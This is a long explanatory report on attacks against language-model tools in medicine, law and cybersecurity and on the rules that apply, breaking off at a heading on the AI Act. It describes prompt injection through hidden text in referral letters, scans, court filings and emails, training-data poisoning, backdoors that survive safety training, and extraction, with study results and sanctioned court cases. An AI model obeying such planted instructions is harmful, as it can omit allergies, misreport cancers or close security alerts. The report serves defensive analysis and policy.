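# How rules in medicine, law and cybersecurity treat attacks on language models

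## How language-model tools are attacked and what kinds of rules apply

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build these models into tools that summarise patient records, check contracts or sort alerts from security software. Like all software, these tools have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. They also have a weakness that other software lacks, because a language model may follow instructions in the documents it is supposed to summarise or check. Laws, regulators' advice and professional rules in medicine, legal practice and cybersecurity now affect what the makers and users of these tools must do about this weakness.

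### How a tool is put together

The model is only one part of a language-model tool. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers on threats and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define a language-model system as a set of software components around a model. These may include a user interface, databases and modules that process inputs and outputs. They point out that such a system faces the ordinary threats to software as well as threats of its own.

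A language-model tool is built on a foundation model, a general model that one company trains and other companies build products on (EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model). The toolmaker often sends text over the internet to a hosted model and gets text back, without having a copy of the model itself. The text begins with the toolmaker's instructions in plain prose, called the system prompt, which describe the job and set limits. The tool then fetches documents relevant to the user's request, such as a patient's old letters, and adds them to the text; engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Many tools also connect the model to other programs, so that when the model writes a line in an agreed format, the software searches a database, sends an email or closes a ticket. An agent is a tool that does this in a loop, feeding each result back to the model until the task is finished.

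*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A weakness in one foundation model can therefore appear in many products whose makers did not cause it.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

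The system prompt, the user's request and the documents all reach the model as one sequence of text. Software cuts that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A token gets the same numbers whether the toolmaker or a stranger wrote it. The model then computes which token is likely to come next. Nothing in this process enforces a boundary between instructions and the material the model is meant to work on.

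Prompt injection exploits this. It is text that a model reads as an instruction, although neither the tool's maker nor its user intended it as one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a request for approval in a CV that a recruiter's tool will score.

Security engineers often compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. David C has the stronger argument on the point that matters most for rule-makers, which is whether the flaw can be fixed. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's input separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. Language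 models have no equivalent, and David C sees a good chance that they never will.

Developers use tags to mark one passage as the user's and another as a web page's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical web text in different tags, so that only the tags differed, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise the tag. They then applied the probe to passages that were written in the style of a model's own reasoning but tagged as the user's words. On one open model, style outweighed the tag, and the probe gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion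 of this kind to 70% where it measured the most.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, for models that run instructions and data through a single pipeline. Their proof uses a guessing game. Someone sees the model's internal representation of a passage and must guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs at a rate of

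$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (trusted and untrusted passages look identical inside the model) to 1 (they never overlap). Any overlap leaves some error. Finite training, moreover, cannot cover the endless ways of encoding the same request. So no defence inside the pipeline can guarantee that a trick of wording never changes a decision such as whether to send an email.

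Pant and colleagues assume that instructions and documents overlap in the model's deeper layers, where its decisions take shape. For raw tokens, the overlap is obvious because instructions and documents share a vocabulary. The proof rules out a perfect defense but does not give the rate at which attacks succeed. Pant and colleagues also list designs the proof does not cover, including processing trusted and untrusted text separately and having a program outside the model's control decide on permissions.

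Measured success rates for attacks are fairly low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers beat all 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Newer models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls another of its models, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external test of this kind. A 2% success rate is less reassuring for an organisation that takes in thousands of documents from strangers than for someone checking a single document.

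### What each attack needs

An attacker's options depend mainly on what they can access, and Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by that access. They also distinguish four kinds of effect: the tool stops working, works incorrectly, leaks information, or produces something its owner has forbidden.

Anyone who can type into a tool has query access, which is enough for direct prompt injection and jailbreaks. In direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the toolmaker's instructions, while in a jailbreak it gets the model to drop restrictions its maker has set. The two terms overlap. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection.

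An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the tool, by controlling something the tool will read, such as a web page, an email, a PDF or a log. The attacker is a third party, and the attack often harms the user, who may see no sign of it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz with a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software, and both assistants solved it correctly.

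Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in training or reference data to change a model's later behaviour. The attacker has to reach the data before the model learns from it or looks it up, which is difficult, but foundation models train on so much material from the public internet that there are many places to try. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until a particular word or pattern appears in the input. A supplier can also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both the customer's own training and additional safety training. Reference data may be an easier target, since a single document in a tool's searchable store can steer its answers.

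In an evasion attack, someone alters an input, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The altered input contains no instructions to the model. For instance, an attacker may make a malicious file just different enough from known ones that a model classifies it as harmless. Researchers have studied evasion mostly in models that classify or predict, but a language model that ranks security alerts performs a similar task.

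Extraction attacks obtain information from a language-model tool. Being able to query the model can be enough for an attacker to recover passages of its training data, copy the toolmaker's hidden instructions or approximate the model itself. It can also be enough to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, which reveals the person's diagnosis if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Documents that a tool has open can also leak if an indirect injection instructs the tool to send them out.

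### Three test cases

Three invented tools can serve as standing test cases.

The hospital assistant summarises a patient's records for the physician before a visit. The records include a referral letter from an outside clinic. An intruder in that clinic's computers has hidden a line in the letter telling AI tools to leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. The summary reads well but omits the allergy, so the physician prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction. The physician and the hospital have to answer for the injury. In another version, the patient planted the line to hide earlier opioid prescriptions, and is therefore both attacker and victim.

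The contract reviewer is a law firm's tool that reads drafts from the other side and lists the clauses a lawyer should check. Suppose one draft contains invisible text telling the tool to describe an unlimited indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses without limit) as standard. The lawyer accepts the clause, the client signs, and some years later the client has to pay. In this case, the attacker can probably be identified and located. Schneier (2026) noted in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that someone has already hidden AI instructions in a document for a court.

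The alert sorter works for a company's security team. It reads logs and suspicious emails, ranks the alerts and closes those it rates as harmless. An intruder leaves a line in a log that falsely describes the break-in as planned maintenance. The sorter closes the alert, and the intruder has weeks to copy customer data. This harms both the company and customers who have never heard of the tool. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, which suggests that attackers already write with such tools in mind.

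The usual engineering advice helps some of these three tools more than others. David C recommends limiting what a tool can do rather than trying to catch every bad sentence, and repeats a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the alert sorter could not close an alert based on a log that an intruder can write to. The advice helps the hospital assistant much less, because the assistant can do harm without special privileges by leaving something out of a paragraph it writes.

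A model can resist a hidden instruction by treating it as data or by dropping the passage, and *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that existing tests cannot distinguish the two. This matters for the contract reviewer because contracts consist largely of sentences that order somebody to do something. A reviewer that skips whatever resembles an order may miss an obligation the client needed to know about.

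### Attack, error, drift and misuse

Each of these tools can produce the same bad output with no attacker anywhere. The hospital assistant may omit the allergy simply because models make mistakes, and Vassilev and colleagues leave inaccuracy of that sort out of their taxonomy. Its performance may also drift, meaning that it changes over time, for example after the hospital redesigns its forms or the developer replaces the model behind the tool. Or the hospital may misuse the tool, say by letting the summaries decide which patients to see first when the maker sells it only as a reading aid. That departs from the intended purpose, which is what the maker says a product is for and which largely decides the rules it falls under. (In the NIST taxonomy "misuse" has another sense, a user's evasion of the owner's restrictions.)

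An attack differs from all of these in that somebody meant the tool to fail. Natanzi and Tang reserve the word for an intentional action by an adversary. But a document seldom shows what its author intended, and *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) notes that real failures often come from harmless text that looks like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and traces from other software. Suppose a nurse writes a note asking a colleague to leave the allergy list out of a form until someone has checked it, and the assistant acts on the note. The nurse has not attacked the tool, but it fails through the same weakness the intruder used. A rule that covers only attacks would miss this case, while a rule about safe performance would cover both but might not require anyone to test the tool against deliberate attacks.

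### The kinds of rule and how binding they are

| Kind of rule | Where it comes from | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Regulation | An agency, using powers that a statute grants | Binds like a statute, within those powers |
| Guidance | An authority's published view of how to meet the law | Does not bind in itself |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
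| Conduct rule | A profession's regulator, bar or court | Binds members of the profession, on pain of discipline |
| Liability after harm | Courts, under the law on negligence, contracts and defective products | Binds after the event, usually through an order to pay damages |

The word "regulation" in the table can mislead, because an EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state.

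Guidance and standards often carry more weight in practice than their formal status suggests. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe the NIST taxonomy as voluntary and disclaim any legal standard, requirement or defence. But a company that needs an agency's approval has good reason to follow that agency's guidance. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. Customers also write standards into contracts, and a court deciding whether a toolmaker took reasonable care may look at what published advice recommended at the time. Drafts and discussion papers rank below finished guidance and standards, since the authority can change or drop them.

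Rules can bind the developer of the foundation model, the toolmaker, the institution that uses the tool, or the individual professional. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, and a deployer as someone who uses it professionally. A toolmaker will usually be the provider and a hospital or law firm the deployer, though a hospital that builds and brands its own assistant could be both.

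These parties have different means of preventing an attack. As *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of CV-screening tools, observes, the strongest evidence that a model can learn to keep instructions and data apart comes from methods that retrain the model. A toolmaker that rents a hosted model cannot retrain it, but can restrict what the tool connects to and screen what comes in. The hospital can decide which outside documents reach the assistant. The physician can open the record and find the allergy there, but this takes time that the hospital bought the assistant to save.

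## What tests and incidents in medicine, law and cybersecurity have shown

Researchers have attacked medical models in experiments, and litigants have tried the same kind of attack on courts. The experimental attacks had high success rates, mostly against models that developers have since replaced. Most of the known attempts in court were caught or never reached an AI tool. None of these studies or cases identifies an injured patient, a client who lost money or a company that lost data.

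### Instructions hidden in medical images and conversations

Hospitals receive many scans from outside, on discs or through shared servers, and someone could add text to them along the way. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such images. They used 18 images showing confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four general-purpose models from 2024 to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to call the organ healthy, and repeated every query three times. They made 594 attacks in total.

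The models missed between 17% and 41% of the cancers without an attack, and between 57% and 92% with one. The results under attack call for caution, because even without an attack the models missed at least one cancer in six, and no hospital should rely on a tool that does that. The set also contained no healthy images, so the test could not measure false alarms.

A radiologist would notice large text across a scan, so the results for faint text matter more for safety. Faint text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It worked much less well on the two Claude models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% with obvious text to 33% with faint text. Clusmann and colleagues also tried two defences: telling the model to behave ethically, and having a second copy of the model check the first. Neither defence helped three of the four models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet,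 the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Two of the same researchers took part in a follow-up on surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a surgical sponge. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. Typed instructions cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. A misleading label on the video cut it to 50% if the label stayed on screen throughout, but only to 71% if it appeared briefly at the start and 73% if it appeared briefly at the end.

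Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A label falsely indicating no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 77%, and a label falsely indicating bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the other clips from 70% to 3%. The researchers then asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering, and the attack distorted those descriptions as well. A surgeon who checked a model's stated reasons could therefore have found support for the wrong answer.

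The highest attack success rates come from a study of medical advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, scripted 12 conversations between a patient and a model. Partway through, their software altered the patient's message to steer the model towards a particular drug or remedy, sometimes citing invented research. They ran each conversation three times on each of three inexpensive models, with and without the attack. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of the 108 others. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

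The headline figure of 94% covers very different kinds of harm. Forty-five of the attacks promoted red ginseng, and the clinicians on the team rated the harm in 27 of those as moderate. At the other extreme, some attacks promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient. Two models recommended it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Lee and colleagues report 33 successes in 36 attempts for the most harmful category and 42 in 45 for the next one down. Their list of scenarios implies that these two results are swapped, so the rate for the most harmful category should be 93% instead of 92%. The difference hardly affects the conclusion.

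A follow-up test of the thalidomide case ran a refined attack five times on each of three leading 2025 models. The attack succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An attack that works just 48% of the time would still succeed in all five runs in about one test out of 40.

The table converts the results of all three studies into failure rates.

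| Study and failure counted | Model | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues: missed cancers | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| | GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| | Reka Core | 41% | 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues: wrong answers about surgical video, typed instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 74% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 55% |
| | o4-mini-high | 35% | 79% |
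| | Qwen 2.5-VL | 30% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues: unsafe advice, 36 attacks per model | GPT-4o-mini | 4% (all three models together) | 100% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | | 100% |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | | 83% |
| Lee and colleagues: thalidomide only, 5 attacks per model | GPT-5 | 0% | 100% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 80% |

These rates are far higher than the single-digit rates in He and Zharmagambetov's public competition and in the tests of Anthropic's Opus 5. The age of the models may explain part of the difference, but the attacker's position probably explains more. In the advice study, the attacker controls the patient's own message, for instance through a malicious browser extension, and models are supposed to follow the user's message. An attacker who plants a line in a referral letter has a weaker position, because developers train models to distrust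 instructions in documents. A competition also attracts many clumsy attempts, while Lee and colleagues had refined their attack before trying it on the leading models.

The medical figures show that models from 2024 and 2025 could be led to abandon a correct diagnosis or recommend a dangerous prescription, but they give no usable estimate of how vulnerable a model that a hospital would buy in December 2026 would be.

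### False facts and poisoned training data

An attacker can sometimes mislead a model with a false fact instead of an instruction. In an experiment described in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, researchers planted a made-up clinical detail in short case descriptions, and models elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. If the hospital assistant relied on a filter that looks for commands in referral letters, the filter would miss a false test result. A human physician could also believe that result, so it is debatable how much of this weakness belongs to the model.

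Injected text affects a model only while the model is reading it, whereas poisoned training data can affect every later user. Alber and colleagues tested such poisoning in a much-cited 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they had an AI model write 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours and put misinformation into The Pile, a widely used training dataset. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines raised harmful output by 4.8%. That took 2,000 articles of roughly 500 tokens each.

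A rise of 4.8% is modest compared with the figures for prompt injection, but it is worrying because it took so little to cause and was hard to detect. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a hospital comparing products by those scores would have had no warning. Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless.

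The experiment did not involve any model in clinical use or measure how hard it would be to get such articles past a developer's filters.

Someone with access to a model's files can attack it more precisely. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to make it repeat false medical claims. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 such claims, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. A dishonest or compromised supplier could carry out this kind of attack.

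### What clinicians found without attacking

At a conference in August 2024, 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, spent about two hours testing GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 1.5, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B with realistic questions rather than attacks. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, a participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement.

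The organisers call this exercise red teaming, but they told participants to assume good intentions towards patients, so it tested for errors, not adversarial robustness. This difference matters when a rule requires "red teaming" without defining it. The exercise also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody recorded the acceptable answers.

Two to four months after the workshop, the organisers ran all 32 prompts on all four models again. Many of the problems first seen in GPT-4o also appeared in the other models. Many other problems did not recur, in some cases even on the model that had originally produced them. Balazadeh and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which 45 of the problems found in a version of GPT-4 were absent from the older GPT-3.5. A newer model can therefore have faults that its predecessor lacked, and a list of known bad prompts goes out of date within months.

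### Hidden text in real lawsuits

Unlike the medical experiments, the court cases involve attempts by people who wanted to win. Most of the known cases are from Brazil. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, found white text on a white background in a worker's claim. According to OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, the claim was for R$842,500 and the hidden text was aimed at any AI system that might process the document. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of that sum, about US$16,000, and referred them for discipline.

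Brazilian labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu. The AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces a court statement that Galileu flagged hidden text in a petition and alerted the judge. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, add that the screening stopped the text before it reached the model. They take the court's AI to be the target, but an instruction to treat the filing lightly and not challenge its attachments would suit an opponent's drafting tool at least as well. The defendant in this case never answered the claim.

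More cases followed within weeks:

- In June, a judge in Paraíba imposed fines of R$32,800 on a lawyer for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).
- The bar in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for the same thing. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that it acted before the court's formal notice had arrived.
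- In July, Galileu caught an attempt in Bahia and the labour court there fined the lawyer, as the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records.

By September, prompt injection had reached Brazil's Supreme Court. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reported that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer who admitted using it and blamed anguish. Justice Zanin denied using AI for votes. On October 1, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported that Justice Moraes had imposed a R$5,000 fine on the lawyer of a defendant in the January 8 riot cases. In early November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) also reported a Supreme Court fine, possibly for one of the same incidents.

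*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* as apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself in the Connecticut Superior Court, filed a motion in July 2026 with tiny white text telling any AI reviewer to agree with it. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd gaps on a paper copy and ordered an explanation. Elliott then hid more messages, including one on the morning of the hearing. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI and called the later messages a joke. The judge did not believe him and withdrew his right to file electronically.

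The hidden text had no effect on any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader punished the attempt anyway.

We know about these cases only because somebody caught them, so they don't show that such attacks fail. In Connecticut, catching the attack took a judge who read on paper. An instruction that worked could go unnoticed because, as Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of the courts, points out in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), a summary can look impartial and still reflect a hidden instruction. The council also states that the risk is no longer merely hypothetical. At least five Brazilian proceedings between May and October 2026 confirm that people have attempted such attacks, but they don't show how many attempts went unnoticed.

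### A legal research tool that could steal passwords

Lawyers' own tools have also had weaknesses. In December 2025, the security firm PromptArmor showed that when Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research platform vLex, processed a malicious document, a counterfeit login screen could appear over the chat and send whatever the lawyer typed to the attacker. The researchers found that related attacks could take over a session or leak data without a click. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use the platform. vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it. Lee and Wood, who describe the attack, mention no victim.

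Lee and Wood conclude that the risk depends on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it, and on what the tool can do with the model's output. They therefore rate the courtroom attempts as the least dangerous incidents and the vLex flaw as the most dangerous. They are right about the password theft. But the ranking fits the contract reviewer less well, because one reassuring sentence about an indemnity is enough to hurt a client. A slanted summary may also stay in the file for years, whereas a stolen password may set off an alarm when it is used to log in from an unfamiliar place.

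### Security tools and company data

Lawyers' example from corporate computing is EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in 2025. Bush and Gray write that a malicious email reportedly made the assistant send out data from connected company services without anyone noticing. They name no company that lost data this way.

They use it to illustrate what security researchers call the lethal trifecta, in which an AI agent can see sensitive data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. If any one of the three is removed, a hidden instruction can no longer be used to steal the data. Natanzi and Tang make the related point that privileges matter, since the same words may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

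The alert sorter shows a limit of using the trifecta as a checklist. Removing every outgoing connection from the tool would not hinder the intruder who described a break-in as planned maintenance. The intruder only wanted the sorter to close the alert, and the theft takes place elsewhere in the network.

For that reason, tests of browser agents and data leaks, including the good recent results for Opus 5, may be a poor guide to how the sorter would behave. The surgical experiment is a closer match in some respects. There too, a model received evidence of danger along with a line of text denying it, and had to judge between them. The false alarms that Zhang and colleagues produced also have a counterpart in security work, since an intruder who can make a sorter raise hundreds of false alerts can hide the real one among them. The surgical results don't show whether a current model reading logs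 would fail as often as a 2025 model watching video, which would have to be tested.

### From a bad answer to an injury

For a patient to come to harm, three things have to happen. Somebody has to plant the text, the model has to follow it, and a clinician has to act on the result:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{planted}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{planted}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{followed})$$

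The prompt-injection experiments estimate only how likely a model is to follow planted text. They don't estimate how likely an attacker is to get the text in front of the model, because the researchers planted it themselves, or how likely a person is to catch the resulting answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no clinician oversaw the conversations, and Clusmann and colleagues recommend human checking as a defence without testing it. Some of the answers would presumably have been easy to catch, since a pharmacist would stop thalidomide for a pregnant patient. A missing penicillin allergy is harder to catch because the reader has to notice an omission.

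The sectors differ most in attackers' motives. In a lawsuit, each side is entitled to send documents to the court and to the other side, and each could gain from misleading a reader. The Brazilian cases show that some lawyers will try this even at the risk of losing their licence. Intruders in a company network also have an obvious motive. Motives are less clear in medicine. Clusmann and colleagues list blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers on hospitals, but few of these would gain from one stranger's misdiagnosis. A patient who hides an opioid history seems a more likely attacker, but the experiments did not cover that case.

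The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, because a large wave of injuries would probably have attracted attention. But a hospital investigating an injury could tell whether an attack or an ordinary model error was responsible only if it had kept the letter exactly as the assistant received it, including any invisible text.

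## Which tools the rules cover

The hospital assistant, the contract reviewer and the alert sorter could all run on the same foundation model and still fall under different rules. Some versions fall under no product rules. The duties that apply depend mostly on the tool's intended purpose and the type of product, and very little on how easily an attacker could fool it.

### Medical devices in US law

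The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, whether or not they contain AI. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act broadly defines a device as an article that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions, and that does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism. Software can meet this definition. FDA can use a product's labels, advertising and design to determine what it is for. A language model sold for spotting sepsis is therefore probably a device, even though the same model is not one when sold for drafting letters.

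In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the exclusion that matters most here, which is for some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. A tool must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
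2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

FDA published guidance interpreting these conditions in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added limits with no clear basis in the statute. FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued another replacement on January 29. The main relaxation concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. FDA will ease enforcement for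 some of this software, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This is weaker than an exclusion because the software may still legally be a device, and FDA can change its enforcement policy.

The January 6 revision did not create a separate category for language models. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the revision does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

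The fourth condition is poorly suited to adversarial attacks. It depends on clinicians being able to catch a bad recommendation by reviewing its basis, but the attacks on surgical video distorted the models' stated reasons as well as their answers. And if a hidden line makes a tool leave out an allergy, there is no recommendation about the allergy to review.

### A chatbot, a note-taker and a triage tool

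Many people ask general chatbots for medical advice. FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The usual reasoning is that the company sells a general tool, even if some users ask it about chest pain. If the company advertised the chatbot to patients for diagnosing chest pain, it would probably be selling a medical device. The exclusion for decision support would not apply, because it covers only tools for professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's policies for device software still apply to tools for patients and caregivers. The models that recommended thalidomide in Lee and colleagues' tests were general models, so the most alarming results in medicine come from products that FDA mostly does not oversee.

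An AI note-taker that only listens to a consultation and drafts the physician's note looks like office software. Commentators disagree on how far the January guidance addresses these tools. Chen (2026) lists new examples of clinical documentation tools among the changes, while Frier Levitt, a law firm, says the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants. Note-takers that do more are harder cases. One that suggests a diagnosis at the bottom of the note has to meet the four conditions, and one that analyses the patient's voice for signs of depression may fail the first condition because it treats the recording as a medical signal.

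A triage tool, which ranks patients by urgency, is the most likely of the three to be a device. It fails the third condition if patients use it themselves. If nurses in an emergency department use it, it may not meet the fourth, because a nurse with a full waiting room may have no time to review why the software ranked one patient below another. Chen describes FDA's 2026 approach to time-critical software as refined, but the statute still requires that professionals be able to check the basis for the software's recommendations themselves.

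FDA returned to the subject on August 18, 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, quotes FDA's principle that it regulates medical devices and not generative AI "as such". FDA's paper notes that agents for documentation and patient outreach may not be devices, but it does not settle what separates devices from non-devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue of critical importance to many developers, and reports that FDA considers some agents to be devices and others not. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, so for now developers have to work from the statute and the January guidance.

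### What FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

Public statements conflict on whether FDA has ever authorised a device with generative AI. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance of what it calls the first medical-device software with patient-facing language models. FDA had made the decision, numbered K253281, on December 23, 2025. After the August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI.

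The product's design explains much of the conflict. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and how the dose is adjusted. Patients report blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice, text or manual entry, and the software computes the dose from the clinician's settings. FDA found the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin system, and classified it with other drug dose calculators. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. It also requires changes made under the company's pre-approved plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* also says that a fixed algorithm sets the dose, while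 the language model handles the conversation.

FDA cleared UpDoc, and if the company describes its product correctly, UpDoc is a regulated device that contains a language model. The spokesperson's statement makes sense if FDA counts a device as generative only when the generative part performs the medical function. That is the most plausible reading, but the decision summary does not confirm it. Either way, the clearance does not set a precedent for a language model that chooses treatments.

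The fixed algorithm limits what an attacker could do, but it still depends on its inputs. If the language model turns a patient's spoken glucose reading into the number the algorithm uses, an error or an attack at that step could produce a wrong dose even if the algorithm works correctly.

Some generative tools also reach patients without clearance. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot, TEMPO, that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

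### The AI Act's two routes to high-risk status

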